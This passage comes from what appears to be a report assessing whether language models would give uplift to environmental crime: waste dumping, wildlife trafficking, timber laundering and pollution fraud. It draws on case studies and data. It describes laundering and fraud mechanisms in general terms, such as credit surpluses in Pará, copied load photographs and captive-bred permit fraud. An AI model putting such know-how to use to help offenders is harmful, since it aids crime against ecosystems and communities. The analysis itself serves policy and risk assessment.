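Paperwork matters most when waste crosses a border, because a container normally cannot pass through a port without it. Under the Basel Convention, the main treaty on international waste shipments, hazardous waste may travel only with the importing country's consent. Clean, sorted recyclables usually need simpler documents, so an exporter who falsely classifies hazardous waste as recyclables can avoid seeking that consent.

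An exporter of illegal waste needs an importer willing to sign for it, as well as a false description. In 2020, for example, Tunisian customs officers seized 282 containers of Italian household waste that the importer had declared as plastic for recycling. The authorities arrested Tunisia's environment minister and several other officials, which suggests that investigators suspected official help. Italy took back most of the containers in 2022.

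Nobody knows how many similar shipments succeed. The *Waste Crime Action Plan* acknowledges that the Environment Agency has historically lacked the data to understand the scale of waste shipments. After an operation at the port of Dover, the agency agreed to share data with the tax authority and began to target shipments it previously could not.

### The bottlenecks in order

No study has measured how often offenders fail at each step, so this ranking is a judgement based on the cases and surveys above. It applies to large-scale dumping in England. Small fly-tipping has no obvious bottleneck, because anyone with a car and a bag of rubbish can do it. For exporters, a willing recipient would rank first and paperwork second. The risk of being caught is not on the list because it currently deters too few offenders, although stronger enforcement could change that.

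1. Land or a site that will accept the waste. Each large operation depends on one, and losing access to it ends the dumping there. The evidence is fairly strong, but Cooke described enforcement as "whack-a-mole", because new sites appear when old ones close. Finding another site is evidently possible for many offenders.

2. Lorries and drivers. Thousands of tonnes cannot move without them, and the taskforce treats seizing vehicles as a way to cause financial damage. There is little evidence that offenders struggle to replace them, however. Local authorities seized only 139 vehicles over fly-tipping in 2024–25.

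3. Contacts, such as brokers and landfill operators who do not check loads. The evidence comes mainly from individual cases. Survey respondents also attributed 35% of waste crime to organised groups, which presumably have such contacts already.

4. Registration, permits and waste descriptions. These are essential for misdescription at licensed landfills but optional for outright dumping. They have been easy to obtain or avoid, and would move up the list if the reforms work.

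5. Knowledge. None of the published cases describes an offender who failed because he did not know how to dump waste. Ignorance is better documented among customers, 43% of whom did not know that waste carriers have to register, and it makes the offender's work easier.

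## What limits wildlife trafficking

Unlike a waste criminal, a wildlife trafficker has to obtain something scarce, move it without ruining it and find a buyer. The difficulty depends on the species, and no single crime script covers them all. According to UNIS Vienna, a United Nations information office, seizures between 2015 and 2021 involved about 4,000 species in 162 countries and territories.

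The trade in ivory and pangolin scales differs enough from the trade in live animals and plants to need a separate crime script. Ivory and scales keep for months or years and usually pass through organised networks to distant markets. Live animals and plants have to reach a buyer quickly, and one person may obtain them, advertise them online and deliver them.

### Ivory and pangolin scales

Midgette and Gore explain that finding and killing elephants and moving their tusks takes coordination, which favours central control. The United Nations' *World Wildlife Crime Report* describes mobile poaching gangs that organisers direct and equip from a distance. Pangolins take much less effort. People catch them with little equipment, sometimes by chance while gardening or walking, and often earn more from the meat than from the scales.

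Hunters receive a small part of the final price. Ivory poachers in Kenya earned about 52 dollars a kilogram in 2018, while the wholesale price in China was 1,000 dollars in 2017 and 1,500 in 2020. A Nigerian poacher might get 5 to 10 dollars for a kilogram of pangolin scales that sells for 450 to 650 dollars on illegal markets in Vietnam and China. Midgette and Gore, who compiled these prices, warn that the data are sparse and old. The gap is still large enough to show that most of the money goes to people between the hunter and the consumer.

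A small number of exporters appear to handle much of the trade in ivory and pangolins. Researchers compared the DNA of 4,320 tusks from 49 seizures and found more than 600 family matches between separate shipments. Shipments containing tusks from the same elephant or its relatives probably came from the same exporters. The researchers concluded that as few as three groups may smuggle most of the ivory that leaves Africa. In the pangolin trade, many hunters supply a relatively small number of exporters, who buy through trusted middlemen and largely set the price.

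Someone outside the wildlife trade who obtains something valuable may not know a buyer. In UNODC's interviews with Indonesian prisoners, one man described catching a tiger in a snare he had set for wild pigs. He kept the bones but took more than a year to find a buyer. Many of the prisoners said the authorities had caught them in sting operations. A chatbot could have helped these men write to potential buyers, but it could not have identified which buyers were police officers.

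Transport workers are much easier to find. Most traffickers use commercial ships and passenger flights, and many of their couriers take part only once or twice, through friends or relatives. Large cargoes are harder to arrange. INTERPOL's *30,000 live animals seized in global operation against wildlife and forestry crime* (2025), a summary of a month of coordinated enforcement, reports that Vietnamese authorities found 4.2 tonnes of pangolin scales and other animal parts on a fishing vessel. A cargo that large takes a network of suppliers and somewhere to store the goods.

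To get wildlife across a border, traffickers often rely mainly on a corrupt official. A review of more than 40 wildlife crime cases in Africa, Asia and Latin America, cited by the United Nations, found that traffickers commonly bribed officials, particularly to obtain false documents and avoid inspections. A newcomer would have to learn which official takes bribes and persuade him that the offer is not a trap. That takes introductions and a reputation, which a language model cannot supply. Established networks already have these connections, and Midgette and Gore point out that they can add new products at little extra cost.

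These networks also adapt without help from AI. Between 2010 and 2015, far more seized ivory was linked to Kenya and Tanzania than to Nigeria and the Democratic Republic of the Congo, but between 2016 and 2021 the order reversed. UN researchers attribute the change partly to a series of prosecutions in East Africa from about 2018. Seizures also depend on where officers look, but the traffickers evidently had contacts on the other side of the continent or could make them.

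### Selling wildlife online

Online sellers can reach buyers without going through an exporter. GI-TOC's *Wildlife has a Facebook problem* (Gray and Haysom, 2026) analyses adverts that monitoring teams in ten countries collected between April 2024 and March 2026. Each team listed threatened or protected species known to be sold online in its region, then searched for them on platforms where a preliminary scan had found such adverts. A data manager checked the results.

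The teams recorded 21,904 adverts on 61 platforms, 74% of them on Facebook. The adverts offered 8,568 live animals and about 258,000 items of meat, body parts and extracts, so the online trade extends beyond pets. Of the Facebook adverts, 84% involved species in CITES Appendix I, for which international commercial trade is generally banned. That figure is weak evidence about the market as a whole, because the teams deliberately chose highly protected species.

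Facebook's share may also partly reflect how easy adverts are to find there. The monitors came across 78% of the Facebook adverts without searching for them, either in groups they had joined or because Facebook recommended them. An automated study of 156 species in the Philippines, *Online wildlife trade in species of conservation concern*, found that trade occurred mainly on web pages indexed by Google and on Twitter.

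About 60% of the adverts that Gray and Haysom analysed included a price, and these prices totalled $66 million. Nobody knows how many items sold. Buyers and sellers usually moved to private messages and paid by bank transfer or through an escrow account, which holds the money until the deal is complete. Sellers offered delivery by courier, by bus or in person. Many also posted screenshots of earlier payments to show that they were genuine, which suggests that gaining buyers' trust is harder than getting their attention.

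A 2026 review in *Nature Reviews Biodiversity* warned that thousands of species of animals, plants and fungi are illegally traded online. Ynetnews' *Illegal wildlife trade spreads across social media, threatening thousands of species* covers the review and adds that more than 1,600 primates were offered for sale in six weeks of mid-2025. That figure almost certainly comes from *Primates for Purchase* (2026), a report on the same period and platforms by the zoo association AZA and the conservation charities IFAW and WWF.

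For that report, a former US wildlife agent searched Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and YouTube every day and contacted sellers whose offers were unclear. Simple searches were enough to find 122 users who had posted 1,131 offers of at least 1,614 primates. The platforms sometimes suspended sellers, but they soon came back with new accounts or different wording.

The count does not show that traffickers sold 1,614 monkeys. Some private ownership and trade is legal in the United States, and 41% of the sellers claimed to have supporting documents, which the researchers could not check. The seller's location was unknown in 960 of the posts. The researchers excluded 45 posts as clear scams but assumed the rest were genuine.

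The prices give some reason to doubt that assumption. Macaques cost an average of $1,005 and capuchins $859, whereas the median price of a primate in a similar study from 2019 and 2020 was $3,800. The studies covered different mixes of species, which may explain part of the gap, but some of the cheap monkeys probably did not exist. A fraudster needs only an attractive advert and a convincing conversation, and a language model can produce both. Better advertising could therefore increase the number of fake offers without causing anyone to take more animals from the wild.

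### Why sellers seldom need to hide

The darknet consists of websites that people can reach only with software that conceals their identity and location. It has large markets for drugs, and conservationists feared that wildlife traders would move there as scrutiny of the open web increased. Harrison, Roberts and Hernandez-Castro (2016), in *Assessing the extent and nature of wildlife trade on the dark web*, searched 9,852 darknet posts for 121 keywords associated with the illegal wildlife trade. Only four keywords produced results, and only one of those results, concerning a cactus that people use as a hallucinogen, might have been part of that trade.

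Researchers at the University of Kent suggested that sellers stayed on the open web because enforcement there was so weak. A second search of the darknet a year later also found little wildlife trade. In Mongabay's *eBay is outselling the darknet in the illegal wildlife trade, fret researchers* (2017), Hernandez-Castro said that criminals could trade openly "without facing charges for the most part".

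The first search covered only sites that visitors could view without registering, as Motherboard's *Why Aren’t Illegal Wildlife Traders Using the Dark Web?* notes. The Kent team later reported a small but growing trade, according to the University of Kent's *Illegal wildlife trade growing on the dark web*, although in most cases the wildlife was incidental, such as reptile skin in counterfeit handbags. The University of Adelaide's *Shining a light on dark web wildlife trade* (2023) describes a much larger search, in which researchers identified 153 species on more than 50 darknet markets. Most of the adverts were for plants and fungi, according to the British Ecological Society's *Dark web wildlife trade investigated by Adelaide research team*. However, the trade in live monkeys shows that many sellers still see no need to use the darknet.

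Traffickers who can advertise openly have little use for advice on concealment. Help with writing adverts probably adds little too, since a photograph and a few words are often enough and Facebook's recommendations bring in an audience for free. Gray and Haysom cite an investigation by the campaign group Avaaz in which Facebook appeared to have removed only 13% of the wildlife adverts found. The investigators reported the rest, but only 43% of those were gone a week later.

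Better enforcement by online platforms could make language models more useful to wildlife traffickers, even if the models themselves stayed the same. Oxford Martin School's *Darknet Usage in the Illegal Wildlife Trade* calls the darknet a "marketplace of last resort" that becomes more attractive as other platforms enforce their rules. If those platforms became good at detecting adverts, sellers would also have more reason to seek help disguising them.

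### Keeping animals alive

For live animals, knowledge could matter more in transport than in advertising. Midgette and Gore cite death rates as high as 60% for some species. At that rate, a trafficker who ships 25 birds delivers 10 alive. If better care reduced the death rate to 40%, he would deliver 15, or 50% more.

It is doubtful that a language model could bring about such an improvement. Traffickers already have a strong incentive to use fast, direct routes, and transport can account for a large share of an animal's retail price. Much of the remaining difficulty lies in equipment and in handling animals, which takes practice. Many species are also legal to keep, so books and owners' forums already offer advice on feeding and housing them.

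Plants pose similar problems. Succulents rot easily and may need controlled temperature and humidity in transit. Some poachers choose dwarf species, which are easier to transport.

### CITES permits and their misuse

Exporting a species covered by CITES normally requires a permit from the exporting country's management authority, the office that administers the treaty there. For species in Appendix II, which may be traded under controls, a scientific authority monitors exports and advises the management authority to limit permits if exports threaten the species' role in its ecosystem.

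The treaty's exception for captive-bred animals gives traffickers a reason to lie about an animal's origin. Between 2000 and 2010, traders exported more than 54,000 birds from the Solomon Islands under captive-bred permits, but investigators later found that the birds were wild-caught. Other traffickers use fraudulent permits or mix illegal python skins into legal shipments. Some zoos and rescue centres have also provided documents for illegal consignments.

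A language model can explain an application form or convincingly describe a breeding farm that does not exist. But the trader still needs an official to issue the permit, and that official may be corrupt or may never visit the farm. The Solomon Islands exports continued for a decade without AI, so the quality of the writing was evidently not a serious obstacle. Writing quality would matter more if officials routinely compared applications with breeding records or inspected the premises, although a well-written form is unlikely to persuade an inspector who finds no breeding birds.

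Many small traders don't bother to get permits. In a survey of 441 succulent collectors, a tenth admitted knowingly moving plants without the required CITES documents. Some orchid buyers told United Nations researchers that taxes, plant health certificates and permits could cost more than the plants themselves. They claimed that the orchids were not from an illegal source and that people smuggled them to avoid the expense and trouble. A language model that explained the paperwork might help some of these buyers trade legally, but it could not reduce the fees.

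### Newcomers and little-known species

The case for meaningful uplift is strongest for trafficking in plants, insects and small reptiles that few people can identify. A collector can post a beetle without a ship or a network of middlemen. During a month-long operation in 2025, officers at one US mail centre intercepted more than 40 shipments of insects and 80 of butterflies from Germany, Slovakia and the United Kingdom. Authorities worldwide seized nearly 10,500 insects, spiders and similar animals, a total that INTERPOL described as a sharp rise.

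That rise is weak evidence of a worldwide trend, because Indonesia alone accounted for about 7,000 of the animals. The yearly totals are also hard to compare. Officers seized nearly 30,000 live animals of all kinds in 2025, up from nearly 20,000 in the operation described in INTERPOL's *Nearly 20,000 live animals seized, 365 suspects arrested* (2025), but the later operation lasted five days longer and took place at a different time of year.

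Succulent poaching provides better evidence that information matters. Poachers have been caught carrying research articles, printed web pages and databases that showed where particular species grow. A language model could find such material faster, translate it and help a newcomer work out which plants are rare. It could also explain permit rules and draft messages to buyers in their own languages. A novice might otherwise need an experienced collector for these tasks.

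The same arrests show that poachers could already obtain the information. Midgette and Gore write that poachers often know more about where plants grow than scientists or conservation authorities do, and that online wildlife sellers already use automatic translation. Language does not seem to keep many sellers out of the market either, because Gray and Haysom's teams found adverts in 21 languages and dialects, with only 12% in English.

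Newcomers may also differ in what they lack. A villager may know where a rare plant grows but not that foreigners would pay for it, while a foreign collector may know its price but not its location. A model could help either of them, but the villager would still need a buyer who trusts him, and the collector would still have to travel to the site and find the plant.

Even a few successful newcomers could do serious damage. UNODC reports that illegal collectors are believed to have recently driven several South African succulents with tiny ranges to extinction. Collectors have also stripped orchids from their habitat soon after scientists first described them. The trade also keeps moving to new species. WWF's *The latest trends in the illegal wildlife trade* describes growing demand for dwarf succulents and plants that grow from bulbs. New restrictions on one species may also push collectors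 towards unprotected relatives. These shifts favour people who can learn about unfamiliar plants quickly.

No published study has measured how many would-be collectors give up because they lack that knowledge. In interviews with people arrested for trafficking succulents, 79% attributed their involvement to their social and economic circumstances, which explains why they wanted the money but not what kept others from trying.

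## What limits illegal logging and the laundering of timber

A large tropical log weighs several tonnes. Illegal loggers need machines, roads, labour and protection to reach the tree, fell it and haul it to a sawmill, which may cut it alongside legal wood. Laundering the timber depends on documents, because loggers who want the legal price or a foreign buyer need papers that show a legal origin.

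Some illegal wood never needs papers. WWF Romania's *Monitoring the application of timber traceability rules* (2026) covers 325 loads of timber that researchers filmed leaving Romanian forests. Only 20 had no registered documents, and 18 of those travelled by van, cart or car trailer and were mostly firewood, probably for local homes. Only two of the 258 trucks lacked documents, so illegal wood that moves by truck usually has papers of some kind.

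### Roads, machines, labour and protection

*Bootleggers Brokers and Buyers* (2026), by the American arm of the Environmental Investigation Agency (EIA), uses satellite images to map an illegal logging operation in the Munduruku Indigenous Territory in Pará, Brazil. Between October 2023 and November 2024, loggers cut about 60 km of roads through intact forest. They entered by a 14 km road from an apparent illegal mine with an airstrip. EIA estimates that they logged roughly 5,000 hectares, and the images show about 1,200 cubic metres of logs piled along the roads.

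Logging on this scale takes heavy machinery, fuel, crews and a year without interference. It seems to have ended in November 2024, when the government began expelling illegal miners from the territory. The timing could be a coincidence, but it suggests that the loggers depended on police staying away.

Loggers can use coercion to secure labour and protection. The Environmental Investigation Agency describes illegal operations that trap local people in debt by lending them chainsaws against fictitious logging quotas. It also reports that traffickers bribe customs officials or armed groups for safe passage. In Papua New Guinea, a logging company confirmed to the Australian broadcaster ABC that it had brought in police officers and was paying for their food and accommodation. Landowners who opposed the logging described beatings and detention in shipping containers. The company denied that the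 officers intimidated anyone.

These requirements keep out newcomers, but illegal logging is evidently still widespread. Satellite monitoring that EIA cites found no authorisation for 47% of the area logged in Pará between August 2023 and July 2024. In a region where logging is a major industry, many people already have the machines and know how to use them.

### How papers make a log legal

A concession gives a company the right to log an area, and a harvest permit sets how much timber it may cut. Chain-of-custody records are supposed to track the wood from the forest to the final buyer.

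*Quantifying timber illegality risk in the Brazilian forest frontier* (Franca, Persson and colleagues, 2023) explains how laundering works in Pará. A permit creates credits, measured in cubic metres of each species. When the owner sells logs to a sawmill, a transport document moves the same volume of credits to the sawmill's account, and the sawmill passes credits on when it sells planks. The system tracks volumes rather than individual logs, so officials can rarely trace a plank to a particular forest. Anyone who holds more credits than wood can use the surplus to sell illegal timber as legal.

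EIA found an example at Fazenda Odila, a property in Pará where the authorities had approved a harvest of 16,921 cubic metres of timber. According to official transport documents, 16,373 cubic metres left the site between November 2021 and June 2022. Satellite images from those months show a small access road but no industrial logging. The timber supposedly went to 11 sawmills, ten of which the authorities had fined in other cases. Products linked to the site, including pig iron made with its charcoal, sold for about 2 million dollars in Brazil and abroad.

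### How much timber has doubtful papers

Franca and colleagues estimated how common such problems were for ipê, a valuable hardwood used for decking in Europe and the United States. They compared 1,262 logging permits with 309,198 transport records from 2009 to 2019 and looked for three signs of laundering.

| Sign of possible laundering | Share of ipê | Share of what |
|---|---|---|
| The permit was suspended, cancelled or had no activation date | 16% | Ipê recorded as leaving Pará's forests |
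| The permit was valid, but the yield per hectare was implausibly high | About 36% | Ipê recorded as leaving Pará's forests |
| Companies sold more ipê than they had recorded receiving | 37–54% | All ipê in Pará's supply chain |

More than three-quarters of the ipê showed at least one of these signs. The average yield on state permits was 1.8 cubic metres per hectare, whereas field surveys in Pará had found 0.7. On the news site SciDev.Net, Kugler reported a similar result from an earlier study, in which more than 70% of 427 permits did not match the national forest inventory.

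These are estimates of risk, and some of the suspect timber may have been legal, because companies choose to log where ipê is plentiful. Franca and colleagues allowed for this by counting only yields above the 99th percentile of simulated plots. The last figure in the table varies widely because it depends on how much of each log a sawmill turns into planks. Ipê is especially prone to fraud and makes up only about 2% of the timber from Brazil's native forests, so the results do not apply to timber in general.

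The study is particularly useful for judging uplift because its data end three years before ChatGPT appeared, when launderers were already moving very large volumes of timber without a language model. They usually did not invent permits, since 98% of the ipê leaving the forest could be matched to a permit that existed.

### Real permits for farms that never appear

Papua New Guinea is the world's largest exporter of tropical logs. *The FCA Logging Scandal* (2025), a report by the campaign groups ACT NOW and Jubilee Australia, describes the country's three types of logging concession. Forest Management Agreements allow selective logging of large areas under long-term limits. Timber Authorities cover small harvests for local use. Forest Clearing Authorities (FCAs) have fewer safeguards and let a developer clear forest for farming or another land use. In 2023, 38% of log exports came from FCAs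 and 23% from Forest Management Agreements.

One clearing permit covered 105,000 hectares for a project meant to grow oil palm and rubber. Over more than ten years, the project exported over 400,000 cubic metres of logs with a declared value of more than 40 million dollars. A 2023 satellite analysis found selective logging over a wide area but only 240 hectares cleared in a way that would allow planting. ABC found no plantations. The company replied that it had started work but that landowners had burned down its nurseries.

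The applications for these permits were not sophisticated. For another project, officials approved a cattle plan that identified no grazing sites and included pages apparently copied from a manual on cattle husbandry. Sometimes loggers did not need approval in advance. A 2022 report by UNODC and the national conservation agency, cited by ACT NOW and Jubilee Australia, found that forest officials authorised illegally taken logs retrospectively and then collected royalties on them.

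Both groups campaign against this logging, and they did not choose their case studies at random. But the government's own audits support their main claim. According to ACT NOW's *Call on Forest Minister and Board to explain failure*, the forest authority found that many projects were not genuine and in mid-2025 recommended cancelling two-thirds of all clearing permits. ACT NOW has found no evidence that the government cancelled any.

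### Copied photographs in Romania

Romania's much more advanced tracking system, SUMAL, requires professional hauliers to register each load of timber and upload photographs of it. For OCCRP's *The Simple Fraud Undermining Europe’s Most Sophisticated Timber Tracing System* (2024), investigative journalists checked more than 7,000 trips by one large haulier. On 244 trips the drivers had uploaded what appeared to be copies of older photographs, and on more than 200 others they uploaded no picture of the wood.

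A police source told the journalists that the haulier had received 49 citations and fines totalling 1,200 euros, less than three euros for each problematic trip the journalists found. The haulier's parent company acknowledged shortcomings in how drivers took photographs but insisted that the wood was legal. A copied photograph does not prove that the wood was illegal, but Romanian police said that offenders often used copied photographs to move illegal timber. The authorities found 2,400 cases nationwide between April 2022 and December 2023.

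This fraud seems to have declined sharply. WWF Romania checked 4,300 transport documents from February 2026 and found no photographs taken of a screen, which it attributes partly to automated image analysis. Ionescu (2026), in *Buzoianu*, reports that an update also stopped drivers from waiting to register a load until an inspector pulled them over.

Even so, 29% of the documents broke at least one rule. Some of these breaches were only unusable photographs, but the most common fraud is now declaring less wood than the truck is carrying. Of the 299 filmed loads that experts could assess, 53 were clearly larger than declared. The cameras covered ten locations, so this is not a national rate. A language model would not help with this kind of fraud, because understating a load takes only one false number.

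### Are false papers scarce or cheap?

In Pará, false papers appear to be easy to buy. A sawmill representative describing the sale of false documents told EIA's investigators that "everyone does it," according to Mongabay's *Fake documents real deforestation drive global trade in illegal Amazon timber* (2025). Many sellers and buyers are also experienced, so they would learn little about paperwork from a chatbot. In a study of known offenders in the Amazon timber trade, almost 60% had more than three previous fines for environmental violations, according to Mongabay's *Amazon fraud 101* (2024).

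Some evidence suggests that credits for the most valuable species are scarce. At Fazenda Odila, the authorities approved 224.75 cubic metres of ipê, and the transport documents account for 224.09. Somebody used almost the entire allowance, which would be unnecessary if ipê credits were easy to get. A credit is an entry in a government database, so a better-written document does not create one. The launderer needs an official to approve a harvest or a company with credits to sell.

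Writing matters more before approval, when the applicant submits a management plan and an inventory of trees. After a workshop with officials and experts in 2025, Pará's prosecutors concluded that the state's system still allowed falsified inventories to hide illegal logging. A language model could make a plan cheaper to prepare and more convincing, but a more convincing plan would help little if officials will approve pages from a cattle manual.

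Forged or misleading papers may be more useful when timber crosses a border, because the official who reads them may not have access to the issuing country's records. WWF Romania's *The fraud discovered in Suceava reveals the second breach in SUMAL 2.0* describes an operator who used fictitious foreign documents for two years to launder about 270 truckloads of wood. The authorities took more than six months to prove the fraud.

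Plywood is a larger example. Earthsight's *Amendments to EUDR could harm EU efforts* estimates that the European Union imported more than 1.5 billion euros' worth of Russian and Belarusian birch plywood through other countries after banning it. According to FEA's *EU Warns of High Risk of Plywood Sanctions Evasion*, the European Commission has warned of misleading invoices, certificates of origin and proof of harvest location in this trade. A language model could help produce such documents in several languages. However, the trade also depends on companies in the transit countries to repackage and relabel the plywood, and those companies already produce paperwork as part of their business.

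### Checks on the forest and the wood

Investigators exposed Fazenda Odila by examining the forest rather than the documents. Satellite images work well for showing that land covered by a permit has not been logged. They are less reliable for detecting selective logging, which may remove only a few trees per hectare, and they cannot show which forest a particular plank came from.

Other methods test the wood itself:

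- Wood anatomy compares the structure of the cells with reference samples. It can often identify a group of related species but may not distinguish between them.
- Chemical tests can also identify species. *Real-Time Wood Chemotyping Using a Low-Cost and Compact Mass Spectrometer* addresses the problem of sawn wood, which has no leaves, flowers or fruit to help an inspector.
- Stable isotopes are forms of an element with different masses. Their proportions in wood vary with local climate and soil, so a laboratory can test whether a sample fits its claimed region. *Traceability of Manilkara huberi Using Stable Isotope Ratio Analysis* applies this method to an Amazon hardwood.
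- DNA can identify a species and sometimes the area where a tree grew, but heavily processed wood may contain too little usable DNA.

A convincing document cannot change the result of any of these tests, but the tests require reference samples and laboratory time. Isotope analysis might show that birch sold as Kazakh grew in Russia, but it is unlikely to distinguish a tree felled inside a concession from one felled illegally just outside it, and it cannot show whether the logger had a permit.

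### What the EU Deforestation Regulation changes

The EU's existing Timber Regulation bans illegal timber and requires importers to check their suppliers. Enforcement can work. After EIA's *Tricks Traders and Trees* (2025) documented suspect timber from five sites in Pará, Dutch authorities confirmed a breach and took action against an importer. But EIA writes that American and European importers often make only superficial checks.

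The EU Deforestation Regulation will replace these rules. It has been postponed several times and is now due to apply from 30 December 2026 to large and medium-sized companies and to certain firms that the timber rules already cover (Mercer, 2026, *EU deforestation deadline puts coffee traceability to the test*). Most micro and small enterprises have until 30 June 2027. The regulation covers seven commodities, including wood, and requires proof that they are legal and have not caused deforestation since the end of 2020. Importers generally have to file a due-diligence statement with the coordinates of the land where the trees grew.

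A launderer will therefore need a plausible location as well as plausible papers. Coordinates for a site like Fazenda Odila would be risky, because anyone with satellite images could see that no one had logged there. Coordinates for a forest with a valid permit and visible logging would be much harder to challenge, even if the timber came from somewhere else.

Pará already records locations, but its experience suggests that coordinates alone will not stop laundering. *Mapping the limits to timber traceability at origin* (Franca, Persson and colleagues, 2025) found that 96% of the logs entering the state's formal supply chain were linked to a permit with coordinates, but only 45% of the logging visible from satellites matched a legal authorisation. Romania faces a similar problem. In a case study on the new regulation, the European Forest Institute (EFI, 2026) notes continuing doubts about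 whether the country's tracking data are complete and reliable.

The regulation could increase demand for help with documents, since suppliers will have to provide more records and keep them consistent. Honest small producers will need that help too. How much it helps launderers will depend on how often European authorities compare the records with satellite images or test the wood.

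## What limits the hiding of pollution by licensed businesses

A factory or sewage works with a pollution permit usually measures its own discharges and reports the results to the regulator, so a business that breaks a limit also writes the record that would reveal the breach. A language model could help write a false record, but businesses could already do that without AI, and physical evidence has exposed some of the largest frauds.

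### How permits and self-reporting work

A pollution permit sets limits and requires the operator to keep records. Ofwat (2019), the economic regulator of water companies in England and Wales, describes the permits for sewage works in its decision to penalise Southern Water, a company in southern England. The Environment Agency issues a permit for each works. For larger works, the permit specifies how much sewage the operator must treat before diverting the excess to storm tanks, and how clean the treated water must be.

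Since 2009 the companies have taken most of the samples themselves. They report the results at least quarterly and must notify the agency of any breach as soon as reasonably practicable. The agency can inspect the works and prosecute them.

The results also affect a company's income, because Ofwat reduces what companies that miss performance targets can charge customers. Between 2015 and 2020, Southern Water stood to lose £16.8 million a year if the share of its population served by compliant works fell from 99.9% to 99.8%. A few bad samples at one large works could therefore be very expensive.

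Other countries also rely on operators to report on themselves. Jurkevicius and Hsu (2026), in *Automated Call for Action*, count 707 incidents that two Dutch coke plants reported to the authorities in 2025. In China, major polluters must install automatic monitors connected to the environment ministry, as Enviliance's *China publishes illegal cases of automated monitoring regulation* explains. Many businesses there also pay outside firms to test their emissions, water or soil.

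### Three cases

Volkswagen's engineers began designing a new diesel engine for the United States in 2006. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion*, they realised that it could not both meet the limit on nitrogen oxides and attract enough buyers. The company fitted its diesel cars with software that reduced emissions during official tests but not on the road, where they reached up to 40 times the limit. It sold about 590,000 of these cars in the United States.

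In March 2014, researchers at West Virginia University published road measurements that did not match the official tests. Volkswagen employees spent the next 18 months giving regulators data and presentations that blamed innocent technical faults. The company admitted the truth in September 2015 and pleaded guilty in 2017. It agreed to pay $4.3 billion in criminal and civil penalties, and the Los Angeles Times (2017) reported that the scandal would cost an estimated $21 billion in total.

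Southern Water hid both discharges of untreated sewage and poor treatment. In *Southern Water Sentencing Remarks*, which explains a £90 million fine, the judge (Johnson, 2021) counts 6,971 illegal discharges from 17 sites between 2010 and 2015. These released an estimated 16 to 21 billion litres of untreated sewage. The company consistently reported no spills from its sewage works at Eastchurch, in Kent, although there were 257 in those six years. Under-reporting at the other sites was less extreme.

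An Environment Agency officer visited Eastchurch in October 2014 and saw untreated sewage overflowing into a creek. The next month, shellfish samples from Whitstable contained high levels of bacteria, which led the agency to an unreported spill from another site.

Ofwat separately found that Southern Water employees, including senior managers, had deliberately prevented treated water from being sampled. The company discovered this in 2017 while collecting documents that Ofwat had requested. It later judged that 170 of 584 missed samples had probably or very probably been missed deliberately. It paid a £3 million penalty and agreed to return about £123 million to customers. In July 2026 a court fined the company again for spills between 2019 and 2021, according to the Environment Agency's *Southern Water fined £7.1 million for sewage pollution*. The company had reported one of those spills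 weeks late.

In China, polluters can buy false results from a testing firm. *表演式采样、伪造数据？* (2026), an article in Southern Metropolis Daily (南方都市报), reports that the authorities caught 1,968 testing firms falsifying data between October 2022 and December 2024 and made about one criminal referral for every 12 firms caught. The environment minister still considered such fraud a serious problem in September 2026, according to Xinhua's *China steps up crackdown on fraudulent practices in environmental monitoring* (2026).

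One firm in Chongqing issued 167 false monitoring reports in just over two years. It earned more than 640,000 yuan from them, or about 3,800 yuan a report, according to 凤凰网's *重庆一公司伪造167份监测报告，三人获刑！* (2026), an official case summary on the news site ifeng. Inspectors discovered the fraud while visiting a chemical company that had hired the firm. A court fined three managers and gave them suspended sentences of seven months.

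### Why these offenders need little help

Southern Water knew what its permits required, so a chatbot that explained them would have told it nothing new. In 2008 it asked the Environment Agency to reduce the flow that its Eastchurch works had to treat from 219 litres per second to 68. The agency did not agree, and the company carried on without enough capacity to comply.

Large companies also employ people to deal with regulators. Volkswagen had an office in Michigan that handled environmental matters. An in-house solicitor at Southern Water wrote that staff had instructions not to communicate with the agency's officers "under any circumstances". Courts later convicted three employees of obstruction but acquitted the company of it.

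Small businesses seldom have such departments, but they can buy help. *环保哨兵”沦为“污染帮凶”，采样员“专业摆拍”的胆子为何这样肥？* (易, 2026), a commentary in China's National Business Daily, describes testing firms that accept jobs for 10,000 yuan and guarantee a pass. Honest firms struggle to compete with them. China Daily reported that a vehicle inspection company bought software to cheat on emissions tests. A court sentenced key staff, including the employee who bought the software, to 8 to 18 months in prison.

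A language model can write a convincing test report but cannot supply a licensed laboratory's official stamp. A model might be more useful to a small manufacturer that does its own monitoring and has no specialist staff, although none of the cases above involves such an offender.

### What makes concealment fail

Hiding pollution usually requires several people to cooperate or stay silent. According to China Daily, courts punished the people who ran two Chinese testing firms for fraud, along with the employees responsible for sampling, analysis and report approval. Any of these employees could have reported the fraud.

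But insiders can go years without alerting the regulator. Volkswagen staff disagreed about the project at a meeting, but a manager authorised it. In 2012, engineers explained the software to two senior employees, who encouraged them to keep hiding it. A manager at Southern Water had known about early spills at Eastchurch since about 2008 and repeatedly asked his superiors to fix such problems. In the published accounts of the three main cases, no employee was the first to alert the regulator. Employees' statements, emails and phones became important once an investigation began.

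These cases probably understate the importance of insiders, because an employee who refuses to take part at the outset may prevent the offence, leaving no court case to study.

Physical evidence did more to expose the frauds, because a false report cannot change a car's exhaust or the bacteria in an oyster. In Chongqing, prosecutors also checked the firm's reports against records of vehicles on motorways and of visitors at customers' gates.

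Regulators can now collect some physical evidence remotely. Caixin's *China Uses Satellites and AI to Ramp Up Pollution Crackdown* (2026) reports that on-site checks in China fell by nearly 40% in 2025, while inspectors found problems at a higher rate. Officials credit satellites, AI and data analysis, although the rate would also rise if inspectors stopped visiting the least suspicious sites.

Physical evidence often arrives late. Volkswagen had been selling the cars for about five years before the researchers published their results, and Eastchurch had lacked capacity since about 2005. Undiscovered frauds may last even longer.

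Getting caught does not always deter a company either. Southern Water had 168 convictions and cautions by 2021, and Johnson concluded that fines of up to a few million pounds had not changed its behaviour. He estimated it gained £36 million from the offences. Even with a £90 million fine, the company could have expected to profit if it thought the chance of prosecution was below 40%. This calculation leaves out Ofwat's penalties and the cost of later repairs.

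A language model could be most useful after the first suspicious measurement, when a company has to explain it. Volkswagen delayed regulators for 18 months with its explanations, and a model might help a smaller company write technical explanations that are consistent with each other. Volkswagen's eventually failed because regulators asked more specific questions and tested the cars themselves. Even so, a longer delay means more pollution. Regulators could use models to check a company's account, but Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *WuYu-EnvLE-Bench* that models were unreliable at detecting contradictions.

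### Does automation remove people who might object?

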